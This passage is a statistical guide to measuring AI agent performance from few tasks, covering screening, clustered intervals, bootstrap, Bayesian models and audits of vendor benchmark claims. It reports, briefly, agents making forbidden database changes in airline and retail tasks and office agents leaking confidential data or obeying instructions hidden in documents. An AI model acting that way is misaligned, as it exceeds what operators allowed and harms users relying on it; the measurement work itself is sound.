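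Only 111 of the 200 tasks, 73 for training and 38 for testing, met these requirements with Qwen3-Next-80B, the model used for screening. Part of the loss comes from the stricter rule for training tasks, which requires each outcome in at least 16% of episodes. The rest is largely *regression to the mean*. A task with a 98% success rate has an 18% chance of showing a failure in ten episodes and passing the screen. Its failure rate in that pilot is then at least 10%, but 50 new episodes will produce about one failure on average, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3%. The screen also rejects useful tasks. A task with a 90% success rate shows no failure in ten episodes 35% of the time, although it would produce five or more failures in 50 episodes more often than not.

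An evaluator who screens tasks this way should expect to lose many of them later, and so should start with more than the final analysis needs. The final success rates should exclude the pilot episodes, because the evaluator used the results of those episodes to choose the tasks.

Each further requirement reduces the sample. Gill and colleagues ran all 214 cases in AgentClinic, a test of medical diagnosis, 50 times per model without screening them first. Qwen3-Next-80B had mixed outcomes on 117. The model could often guess the diagnosis without ordering any medical tests, so the researchers kept only the 33 cases on which it clearly did worse without them. Thirteen of these were among the usable test cases.

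The final comparisons use 13 to 50 test tasks, depending on the benchmark and model. When Gill and colleagues restricted the comparison to tasks usable for all three models, 12 remained on τ²-bench and four on AgentClinic. They warn that with 12 tasks, a single task can move the average by several points, and they treat these results only as a check on the main ones.

The design was still enough to answer their main question. Given about 33 labeled attempts at a new τ²-bench task, their method ranked the remaining complete episodes of that task with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.95. This is consistent with the weak results Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got from early predictors, because those predictors used only the first few turns and had no earlier attempts at the task to learn from.

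### Mixed-outcome tasks are a different population

A success rate calculated only on mixed-outcome tasks is a poor measure of the agent's performance. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Wilson Lee (2026) analyzed 22 models on the 108 tasks of Toolathlon, a test of office and programming work with many software tools. Each model attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three complete attempts, the model always succeeded in 286, always failed in 1,485 and had mixed outcomes in 515.

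A mixed combination succeeds in one or two of its three attempts, a rate of 33% or 67%, so any model's average over these combinations must lie between those values. The figures for mixed tasks in this table follow from Lee's published counts and rates.

| | Success rate, all tasks | Success rate, mixed-outcome tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 43.5% | About 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | About 46% |
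| All 22 models | 24% | 49% |

One model succeeds about 12 times as often as the other, but on mixed-outcome tasks they look almost equal. An evaluator who uses such tasks for a within-task comparison should therefore separately report each model's success rate across all tasks.

The mixed combinations suit Lee's purpose, which is to study how a model's successes differ from its own failures on the same task. For each task, he listed the tools used in most of the successful attempts by other model families. Successful attempts matched this list more closely than failed ones, by 0.060 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077).

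That interval treats 488 combinations of model and task as independent, but they come from only 67 tasks, and models working on the same task share nearly the same list of tools. The interval is therefore probably too narrow for a claim about new tasks. The direction of the result is much more reliable, because the average difference was positive in 54 of the 67 tasks. If successes and failures were equally close to the list, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 studies.

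Lee also interprets the 1,485 combinations that always failed as gaps in ability, which more reliable behavior can't fix. Three attempts are too few for that conclusion, because a model with a 20% chance of success fails all three about half the time. In some of these combinations, the model can complete the task, but not reliably.

### Eleven forbidden changes

The number of tasks matters even more when some outcomes are rare. Im ran 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench with two models, four configurations of safety checks and three repetitions of each combination, for 24 episodes per task and 2,160 in total. The 120 labeled episodes cover both domains, all configurations and different patterns of disagreement between automatic evaluators.

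The paper doesn't give the number of tasks behind the 11 forbidden changes, but its other figures suggest that forbidden changes were concentrated in a minority of tasks. Without safety checks, the agents made 60 forbidden changes in 540 episodes, 58 of them in the airline domain. Each task had six episodes without safety checks, so the 60 changes came from at least 11 tasks. The rate of forbidden changes was 11.1%, and Im obtained an interval from 6.1% to 16.5% by resampling whole tasks. That is about twice as wide as the interval for 540 independent episodes, which implies a design effect of nearly 4. If forbidden changes were spread evenly over a dozen tasks, 11 changes chosen at random would come from about seven of those tasks.

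The number of independent violations affects how we assess GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught all 11 violations when it had the policy. If a judge catches each violation with probability *p*, it catches all of *m* independent violations with probability p^m. The lower end of a 95% interval for *p* is the value that makes this probability 2.5%, which is 0.025^(1/m).

| Independent violations | All caught: lower bound on the catch rate |
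|---|---|
| 11 | 72% |
| 7 | 59% |
| 4 | 40% |

If the 11 violations carry only as much information as four independent ones, the judge might miss more than half of all forbidden changes. The same calculation applies to GPT-4.1 mini, which passed all 11. It could handle as few as 72% of violations correctly if the 11 are independent, or as few as 40% if they amount to four.

Im also tested a simple rule that compares whether a task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. The rule also caught all 11 forbidden changes, but the study counted an episode as a forbidden change only if the agent had made a change the task didn't call for, so the rule could hardly have missed one. Its perfect result on this class therefore isn't evidence about how it would handle other errors. It caught 24 of the wider set of 53 episodes in which people judged the agent's decision about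 changing the database to be wrong.

Labeling takes time, and evaluators can improve the balance by choosing which episodes to label. An automatic rule like this one can check all 2,160 episodes and flag likely violations. The evaluator can then label one flagged episode from each task before labeling a second from any. They can also label a random sample of unflagged episodes to find violations the rule misses. The resulting sample deliberately overrepresents violations, so estimating an overall rate from it requires weights, as Im used. Certificates for automatic judges, such as the one by Gan and colleagues, also depend on how many tasks the judge's errors come from.

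### When nothing goes wrong

An evaluation may find no violations at all. This doesn't show that the rate is zero, but it does set an upper limit. If an agent violates a policy on a share *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no violation on *n* independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. The largest *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is a one-sided bound, since only the upper limit matters here. The two-sided convention used for the 11 forbidden changes would give about 3.7/n.

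| Independent tasks without a violation | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Repeated episodes do not count as additional tasks in this formula. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks 50 times each and never breaks a rule. The upper bound on its average violation rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, for those 20 tasks, but still 14% for new tasks. If the agent always broke a rule on 10% of all tasks, a random set of 20 would include none of those tasks 12% of the time, and no number of repetitions would reveal the problem.

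If every task carried the same small risk, the 1,000 episodes would count as independent and the bound of 0.3% would hold for new tasks too. But an evaluator who has seen no violations can't tell whether they cluster in certain tasks, so 3/n is the safe choice. Repeating tasks still helps find violations that occur only sometimes. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its attempts at a task, an evaluator will probably miss the violation with one episode but will almost certainly see it with 50.

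Safety tests often have few tasks for each kind of violation. The test of office agents by Li and colleagues has 24 safety tasks, which agents attempted five times each. The tasks cover five kinds of unsafe behavior, such as leaking confidential data or obeying instructions hidden in a document, so each kind has about five tasks. An agent that passed every attempt at five tasks of one kind could still fail on up to 45% of new tasks of that kind. Low rates above zero can also depend on very few tasks. The lowest rate of unsafe actions among fully equipped agents was 7%, or about eight of 120 episodes, and those eight could have come from as few as two tasks.

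The count should include only tasks that give the agent a chance to break the rule. Suppose a retail test has 40 tasks, but only eight include a request that the agent should refuse. If the agent makes no forbidden changes, the upper bound on its rate of forbidden changes is about 7% for retail requests with the same mix, but 31% for requests that it should refuse. Im suggests that forbidden changes may have been much rarer in retail (0.8% of episodes without safety checks) than in the airline domain (19.3%) because relatively few of the retail tasks require a refusal.

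## Computing an interval when there are few tasks

The planning formulas calculate margins of error with a multiplier of 1.96, which assumes that the evaluator knows the variances. With few tasks, the evaluator has to estimate the variances from very little data, and methods that give similar intervals on 500 tasks can give very different ones on five.

Suppose an agent attempts five randomly drawn tasks ten times each:

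| Task | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Task average | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 20% |

The score is 60%. Treating the 50 episodes as independent would give an interval from 46% to 74%.

### A t-interval on the task averages

The simplest honest method reduces each task to one number and ignores the number of episodes from then on.

1. Average the episodes of each task, which gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2.
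2. Calculate the standard deviation of these averages, dividing by n − 1. Here it is 0.274.
3. Divide by √n to get the standard error, 0.274/√5 = 0.122.
4. Multiply by the 97.5th percentile of Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five tasks this is 2.776, so the margin is 34 points.

The interval runs from 26% to 94%. Computing it doesn't require an estimate of ρ, because the spread of the task averages already reflects both the differences between tasks and the chance variation within each task. The multiplier is larger because five numbers give a poor estimate of a standard deviation.

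If the results varied slightly more, the upper end of the interval would pass 100%. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale prevents this. The log-odds of 60% are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and the standard error on that scale is 0.122/(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.51. Adding and subtracting 2.776 standard errors and converting back to percentages gives an interval of 27% to 86%.

The t-interval assumes that task averages roughly follow a normal distribution, but agents often solve a task every time or never. If an agent always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest, it will solve all five tasks in 59% of random draws of five. The standard deviation is then zero, so the interval is the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate of 90%. The same thing happens in 35% of draws of ten tasks and 12% of draws of 20.

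When every task has the same all-or-nothing result, the evaluator can treat each task as a single success or failure and use a method made for such data. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* is based on exact binomial probabilities and covers the true rate at least 95% of the time. For five successes in five tasks, it runs from 48% to 100%. The *Wilson interval* is an approximation that is usually narrower:

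[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate and z is 1.96. For five successes out of five, the interval is 57% to 100%. Both methods also suit any evaluation with one episode per task.

### Resampling whole tasks

The *task-level bootstrap* imitates the drawing of new tasks by drawing repeatedly from the tasks at hand. Li and colleagues chose it for their office agents after the pilot that put ρ at 0.48. They calculated their intervals as follows:

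1. Turn each episode into a 1 or a 0. For the success rate, a score of at least 0.8 counts as 1. For the rate of unsafe actions, a score below zero does.
2. Average these values within each task.
3. Draw as many tasks as the evaluation has, with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all.
4. Average the drawn tasks' averages.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a total of 10,000 draws, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

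The five-task example has only 3,125 possible ordered draws, so the percentiles can be worked out exactly. They are 38% and 80%. This interval is 42 points wide, while the t-interval is 68 points wide.

The bootstrap interval is too narrow because it divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1 when estimating the spread of the task averages, and because it ignores how uncertain that estimate is when there are few tasks. Together, these make it about 1.96 × √((*n* − 1)/*n*) / *t* times as wide as the t-interval, where *t* is the t-interval's critical value. The last column below shows how often a nominal 95% bootstrap interval would contain the true rate if task averages were normally distributed.

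| Tasks | t multiplier | Bootstrap width compared with t-interval | Actual coverage of the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 91% | 93% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 98% | 95% |

With 20 tasks, Li and colleagues' method gives an interval that is slightly too narrow. They describe the method as conservative because it treats each task as the independent unit, and it is conservative compared with resampling episodes. Their interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 42% to 82%, and using the t multiplier would widen it to about 41% to 85%.

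The problem is more serious when every task has the same result, because every resample then has the same average. Without instructions for using the office services, Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of the 20 ordinary tasks and took no unsafe action on any of the 24 safety tasks. The published intervals for both rates run from 0% to 0%, but by the rule of three, the data are compatible with a success rate of up to 15% and an unsafe-action rate of up to 12.5%.

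METR also resamples the episodes within each drawn task, which counts the random variation within tasks twice, because the task averages already include it. In the five-task example, this would raise the margin from about 21 to about 24 points. The increase partly makes up for the bootstrap interval being too narrow, but this is a coincidence and cannot be relied on with other data.

Published advice conflicts on whether to use the bootstrap. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) proposes it for evaluations with several model runs per input. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, strongly advises against it for fewer than 100 items. He simulated evaluations with pass-or-fail, continuous and five-point scores, and also drew small samples from the results of large benchmarks. Nearly all versions of the bootstrap gave intervals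 that were too narrow. One version, the smooth bootstrap, reached 95% coverage on continuous and five-point scores, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results and a t-interval on a log-odds scale for continuous scores. His published tests use one score per item, so they don't directly cover repeated episodes. But averaging each task's episodes gives one score per task, so the warning about the bootstrap should still apply.

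### Clustered standard errors with few groups

Miller's clustered standard error has the same weakness as the bootstrap. In the five-task example, with tasks as the groups, the standard error is 11 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives an interval from 39% to 81%. The problem is worse when the groups are task families, because an evaluation with 200 tasks may have only five families.

Economists encountered this problem in studies that compare a few states or schools. In 2002, Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey proposed a correction that enlarges the standard error and uses a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the sizes of the groups. For a plain average over groups of equal size, the correction gives the t-interval computed from the group averages.

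In 2008, A. Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed the *wild cluster bootstrap*. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning the precision of LLM evaluations, cites both remedies. For an agent's success rate, the wild cluster bootstrap works like this:

1. Assume a true rate, such as 50%, and subtract it from every result.
2. For each group, flip a coin. On heads, reverse the sign of all the group's deviations together.
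3. Calculate the t-statistic, which is the average deviation divided by its standard error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Reject the assumed rate if the t-statistic of the real data is further from zero than at least 95% of the simulated ones.

The 95% interval consists of all the rates the test doesn't reject. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller found that with five to 30 groups, ordinary clustered tests reject true hypotheses too often. In their simulations, their method could reduce the false-positive rate from 10% to the intended 5%.

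The method needs at least six groups. Five groups have 32 patterns of signs, which come in mirror-image pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%. The test therefore can't reject any rate at the 5% level, and the interval for the five-task example runs from 0% to 100%. Matthew Webb suggested drawing from six multipliers instead of flipping a coin, which gives finer p-values but no new information about other groups. James MacKinnon and Webb later found that the method fails when a treatment affects only a few of the groups. An evaluator could run into this problem when testing a new tool that is useful in only two of 12 repositories.

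### Bayesian models of the task success rates

A hierarchical Bayesian model describes how success rates vary between tasks and then calculates which average rates fit the results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, provide a short program for one such model. They wrote it for questions grouped by topic or text, but it works equally well for episodes grouped by task. The model has four parts:

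1. The agent's average success rate θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. A number *d*, which controls how similar the tasks are, comes from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.
3. Each task's success rate comes from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ).
4. Each episode succeeds with its task's rate.

The number of successes on a task then follows a *beta-binomial distribution*. To fit the model, the program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and *d* from their starting distributions, called *priors*, and weights each pair by the probability that it would produce the observed results. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ, which is about 32% to 79% for the five-task example.

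This interval is narrower than the t-interval because the model rules out rates outside the range 0 to 1 and includes a prior for how much tasks differ. In this model ρ equals 1/(d + 1), so the prior for *d* is also a prior for ρ. Under it, the median of ρ is about 0.59, and there is only a 5% chance that ρ is below 0.25. This prior fits many of the agent evaluations with measured correlations, but it is still an assumption. Fixing ρ at 0.5 would move the lower end of the interval to about 28%, and fixing it at 0.2 would move it to about 37%. The upper end would stay near 79%.

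The prior matters most when all results agree. Suppose the agent had succeeded in all 50 episodes. The lower end of the interval would be 54% if ρ were 1, because the data would amount to five successes, and 93% if ρ were 0, because they would amount to 50. Unanimous results provide little information about ρ, so where the lower end falls between these limits depends heavily on the prior. The interval still has a nonzero width, but an evaluator who uses it should report the prior and the interval under at least one alternative.

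A larger statistical model can add levels for task families or domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) presents a framework for such models, designed for evaluations that are nested and expensive to run. A level for families also needs a prior for how much families differ, and data from only three or four families can do little to correct a badly chosen prior.

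Some Bayesian intervals don't cover new tasks. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives each task its own prior, which leads to simple formulas but doesn't link the tasks to a wider population. Its interval therefore describes only the average over the tasks tested. With uniform priors, that interval would be about 47% to 69% for the five-task example.

### The case against the normal formula

Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators shouldn't use the normal formula (the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) with fewer than a few hundred data points. The formula relies on the *central limit theorem* (the "CLT" in their title), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution.

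In their basic simulation, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal formula contained it 92.5% of the time. Calculating the coverage directly from the same assumptions gives about 87% for 30 questions, 77% for ten and 50% for three. Much of the shortfall comes from data sets in which the agent passes every question or fails every question, because the formula then gives an interval of zero width.

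The bootstrap also gave coverage below 95%. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval had close to 95% coverage at every sample size. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior and takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

When questions were clustered, only the beta-binomial model had the intended coverage at all data set sizes. The ordinary normal formula and Miller's clustered version both fell below it on small data sets. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals also failed, because they assume independent questions.

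This comparison favors the Bayesian model because the simulated data came from the priors it assumes. When that is true, a correctly computed 95% Bayesian interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates concentrated near 50%, 83% or 17%, and with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The clustered model stayed close to the intended coverage. But these variations changed the average rate but kept the same distribution of *d*, so they don't show how the model performs when tasks are much more or less alike than the prior implies.

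The researchers also tried t-intervals when comparing two models on separate sets of questions. Coverage improved, but with very small samples the intervals were more than 100 points wide. The researchers concluded that such intervals weren't useful, and they are indeed no help in choosing a model. However, narrowing them without adding tasks requires an assumption about the tasks that a reader may not share.

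Bowyer and colleagues agree that the simpler formula usually works when its assumptions hold. They say they avoided naming an exact minimum sample size because it would depend on the evaluation. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, no worse on large data sets and much better on small ones. They therefore disagree little with Miller, who recommends the formula for large evaluations.

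Arawjo found that Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions gets worse beyond about 125 questions. A likely reason is that the method draws its candidate values from the prior, and few of them fit a large data set well.

### Comparing two agents on few tasks

With several episodes per task, an evaluator can apply the t-interval to the differences between the two agents' average scores on each task. With one pass-or-fail episode per agent and task, Arawjo recommends an interval that Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published in 2012. To compute it, the evaluator adds one to the number of tasks that only the first agent passed and one to the number that only the second passed, then applies the formula based on the normal distribution.

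Suppose two agents attempt the same 20 tasks, and the new agent solves every task the old one solves, plus five more. The gain is 25 points, and the normal formula gives an interval from 6 to 44. The Bonett–Price interval runs from 1 to 44, so the evidence for any gain is much weaker. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price method had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and ran much faster.

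Comparing many agents requires a further correction for the number of comparisons. Li and colleagues found a 24-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on their 20 ordinary tasks, with a p-value of 0.006. This was one of 45 comparisons, and the gap was no longer significant after the correction.

### Approximate certificates and empty guarantees

All the methods so far are approximate when tasks are few and have several episodes each. Gan and colleagues compared such a method with stricter ones in their work on automatic judges, where the aim is to reject as many failed episodes as possible without human review. Their certificate based on the task-level bootstrap works as follows:

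1. Set an error budget, such as 10% real successes among the rejected episodes, and list 40 possible thresholds for the judge's score.
2. For each threshold, count the rejected episodes of each task and how many of them were really successes.
3. Draw whole tasks with replacement, add up both counts and divide to get an error rate. Repeat this many times.
4. Accept the threshold if the 99.875th percentile of these error rates is within the budget. The percentile is so high because the 5% risk is divided among 40 thresholds.
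5. Use the accepted threshold that rejects the most episodes.

The simulations covered 20, 50, 100 and 500 tasks, with about eight episodes per task, ρ of roughly 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8, and 300 trials of each combination. With the new certificate, which resamples tasks, the true error exceeded the 10% budget in at most 1% of trials, even with 20 tasks. However, the certificate that ignores clustering also passed these simulations, and it later failed an audit on real data. The simulations therefore show that the new certificate is safe under those conditions, but not that resampling tasks makes it safe.

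Three methods account for clustering more cautiously. The first divides the sample size by the design effect, the second uses one episode per task, and the third applies Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution of task averages. The table shows the share of episodes each method allowed the judge to reject in the simulations with ρ near 0.8.

| Tasks | Task-level bootstrap | Design effect | One episode per task | Hoeffding |
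|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 58% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 59% | 58% | 58% | 0% |

With a 10% budget, none of the three stricter methods rejected any episodes on the seven real collections. The bootstrap certificate allowed the judge to reject 30% to 84% of episodes wherever the judge was good enough. When Gan and colleagues applied thresholds chosen on one set of tasks to other tasks, the error rates were 0.8% to 3.7%.

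With 40 thresholds, an exact bound needs at least 64 independent rejected episodes to certify an error rate below 10%, even if none of them succeeded. This explains the empty results in the smaller collections. Six of the seven collections have between 7 and 84 tasks, and the judge rejects episodes from only some of those tasks. The largest has 382 tasks, but its judge was too weak for any method to work.

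The bootstrap certificate can give an answer with so little data partly because it can't account for errors that don't appear in the sample. If no rejected episode was a success, every resample has an error rate of zero and the threshold passes, however few tasks there are. On the collection with seven tasks, the certificate would have approved rejecting 62% of episodes. Gan and colleagues don't use that figure because their simulations go no lower than 20 tasks. They describe the certificate as an approximation without a proof for small samples.

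A team deciding which failed episodes to skip can reasonably accept the approximation if it checks a sample of the rejected episodes. A regulator deciding whether a dangerous failure is rare should prefer the strict method, because an empty certificate correctly shows that there are too few tasks to rule the failure out. If the evaluator chooses one threshold in advance, using other tasks, the strict method needs only 29 independent rejected episodes without a success instead of 64.

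For an ordinary success rate, you can also pick one episode per task at random and use the Clopper–Pearson interval. This gives at least 95% coverage for any ρ, as long as the tasks are a random sample. If three of the five chosen episodes succeed, the interval runs from 15% to 95%.

### Choosing a method by the number of tasks

If the claim extends to new task families, the numbers below refer to families instead of tasks.

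With fewer than 10 tasks, the results for each task are more informative than any interval, and the safest claim is about those tasks alone. If a claim about new tasks is unavoidable, the t-interval on the log-odds scale is a reasonable choice, or the Clopper–Pearson interval if coverage must be guaranteed. Bootstrap intervals are too narrow with so few tasks. Arawjo's software does not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

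With 10 to 30 tasks, the t-interval on task averages is a good default. A beta-binomial model can give a narrower interval if the evaluator has good reason to expect a certain range of ρ, for example from a pilot with a similar agent. The Wilson interval is better with one episode per task, or when the agent always solves or always fails every task.

With 30 to 100 tasks, the widths of the t-interval and the task-level bootstrap interval usually differ by less than 6%. The bootstrap is then useful mainly for measures without a simple formula, such as METR's time horizon. Success rates near 0% or 100% still need care, because the information comes from the few tasks with the rarer result. For example, an agent that always solves 97% of tasks and never solves the rest has a 40% chance of a perfect score on 30 tasks.

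With more than 100 tasks, the methods give nearly the same interval when the success rate is well away from 0% and 100%, so the normal-approximation formula is adequate. Dependence between tasks is then a greater risk than the choice of formula.

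## Judging a result reported from few tasks

Suppose a company announces that its new agent B beats its old agent A by 62% to 54%, with "p below 0.001", and concludes that B is better at this kind of work. It ran each agent for 1,000 episodes, described in a footnote as 25 on each of 40 tasks. If the company has published the results for each task, readers can check its conclusion.

### Auditing the announcement

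The audit starts with the number of distinct tasks, which isn't always easy to find. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) refers to "267 tasks" on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but Wang says Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. Since 267 is 3 × 89, the 267 are probably three episodes of each of 89 tasks.

The company evidently calculated its p-value with a test that treats all episodes as independent, ignoring which ones share a task. Under that assumption, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46/1,000), or 2.2 points. The 8-point lead would then be 3.6 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003.

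The results for each task look like this:

| Number of tasks | A's successes on each | B's successes on each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 points |
| 12 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 points |
| 8 | 7 of 25 | 24 of 25 | +68 points |
| 4 | 21 of 25 | 7 of 25 | −56 points |

The correct test for a claim about new tasks uses one number per task.

1. Subtract A's success rate from B's on each task. The average difference is 8 points.
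2. Calculate the standard deviation of the 40 differences, which is 35 points.
3. Divide by √40 to get a standard error of 5.5 points.
4. Multiply by 2.02, the value from the t-distribution for 40 tasks. The margin is 11 points, so the interval runs from about −3 to +19 points.

The p-value is now about 0.15. The agents differ on only 12 tasks, with eight favoring B and four favoring A. Two equally good agents would split 12 tasks at least this unevenly about 39% of the time.

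The company is right about these 40 tasks, however, because chance variation between episodes gives B's 8-point lead a standard error of only 0.9 points. The company could write: "B beat A by 8 points on our 40 tasks (95% interval 6 to 10). For new tasks of the same kind, the interval is −3 to +19."

The result doesn't show that B is better at this kind of work in general. It doesn't show that the two agents are equally good either, because a true lead of 15 points would also fit the data. If both agents cost the same, B is still the better choice, but a customer shouldn't pay much extra for it on this evidence.

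Running unlimited episodes on the same tasks would have lowered the standard error for new tasks only from 5.5 to 5.4 points. To detect a true 8-point lead with 80% power, the company would need about 150 tasks with 25 episodes each, or about 250 tasks with one episode each. The second design needs a quarter as many episodes as the company ran.

The result could be weaker still if some tasks are related. Suppose five of the eight tasks that favor B come from one code repository, and all the other tasks are unrelated. B may just have learned to handle that repository. Miller's clustered formula then gives a standard error of about 8.6 points.

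### When only the scores are public

Many announcements give two scores and a number of tasks, but no results for individual tasks. A reader can then calculate how consistent the lead would have to be across tasks to count as significant:

largest standard deviation = lead × √n / t

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *t* is the multiplier from the t-distribution. If the per-task differences between the agents have a standard deviation above this limit, the lead isn't significant for new tasks. In the invented example, the limit is 25 points and the standard deviation is 35.

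The table applies the formula to four leads from 2026. The first two come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, and the third from Vals AI. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate business software through a browser, is the source of the fourth.

| Comparison | Tasks | Lead | Largest standard deviation |
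|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra, FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | 4.4 points | 13 points |
| Mythos 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 6.5 points | 27 points |
| Fable 5.1 over Opus 5, RSI Index | 5 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Opus 4.7 over Opus 4.6, SaaS-Bench | 106 | 0.7 points | 3.6 points |

Two versions of one model can differ by similar amounts on every task. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same checkpoint, and the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the standard error from randomness in the episodes. Models from different companies usually have less similar strengths, so a limit of 13 points is hard to meet. A limit of 2.4 points would require nearly the same lead on every task. Fable 5.1 led on four of the five tasks in the RSI Index, but two equally good models would produce a split at least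 that uneven 37.5% of the time.

Some leads are large enough that readers can tell they are statistically significant without seeing results for individual tasks. On the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and its predecessor Fable 5 scored 24.7%. The two models' success rates on any one task can differ by at most 100 points in either direction, and within that limit a 28-point average lead on 70 independent tasks is always significant.

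### Error bars in current practice

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 17.1% chose any of their tasks by random sampling, so even a correctly calculated interval would often have assumed a random sample that was never drawn. These figures are approximate, because second reviewers who checked 46 of the papers agreed only moderately with the first. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it isn't limited to agents.

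*FlyAOC* (2026), which tests agents that gather facts about fruit fly genes, lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld as influential benchmarks published without formal confidence intervals or significance tests. It attributes the omission to the high cost of running agents.

Practice in 2026 varied, even within a single document. The first four rows of this table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the last row comes from Shi and colleagues.

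| Benchmark | Tasks | Episodes per task | Stated error bar | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10 or 15 | Standard error of 1.6 to 2 points | Episodes treated as independent |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 10 or 12 | Standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points | Choice of tasks and luck in episodes |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 1,235 | 5 | ±0.92 points | Unclear, probably variation between runs |
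| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | 5 | None | Nothing |
| SaaS-Bench | 106 | Apparently 1 | None | Nothing |

The first two rows are not comparable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% in 990 episodes and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% in 660. The formula for independent episodes gives standard errors of 1.6 and 1.9 points, which match the stated range. The same formula gives 1.9 points for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science, but the stated standard errors there are about twice as large, so they must include differences between tasks.

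Anthropic explains that any given model solves two-thirds of the science tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. Most of the uncertainty in Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores also comes from the tasks. The leaderboard margins for those 66 tasks implied a ρ of about 0.64, which would put the standard error for new tasks at about 5 points. But the margins themselves cover only variation between runs, so a reader who compares the two stated ranges would wrongly conclude that the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores are twice as precise.

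The ±0.92 points reported for the Legal Agent Benchmark are labeled "n=5", which suggests that they measure variation between five runs. But they could also be the standard error for new tasks, which would be 0.92 points if ρ were about 0.6. The difference matters little with 1,235 tasks, because at the model's score of 19% the standard error for new tasks can't exceed 1.1 points unless the tasks come in families. With 40 tasks, it could determine whether a lead is convincing.

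FrontierSWE v2 gives no error bar, but counting the tasks on which one model beat another partly makes up for that. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 and Opus 5 scored 0.52. Fable 5.1 led all other models on 22 of the 33 tasks on which every model had a score, so it beat Opus 5 on at least 22. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 about 8% of the time, so the evidence that Fable 5.1 is better is suggestive but not conclusive.

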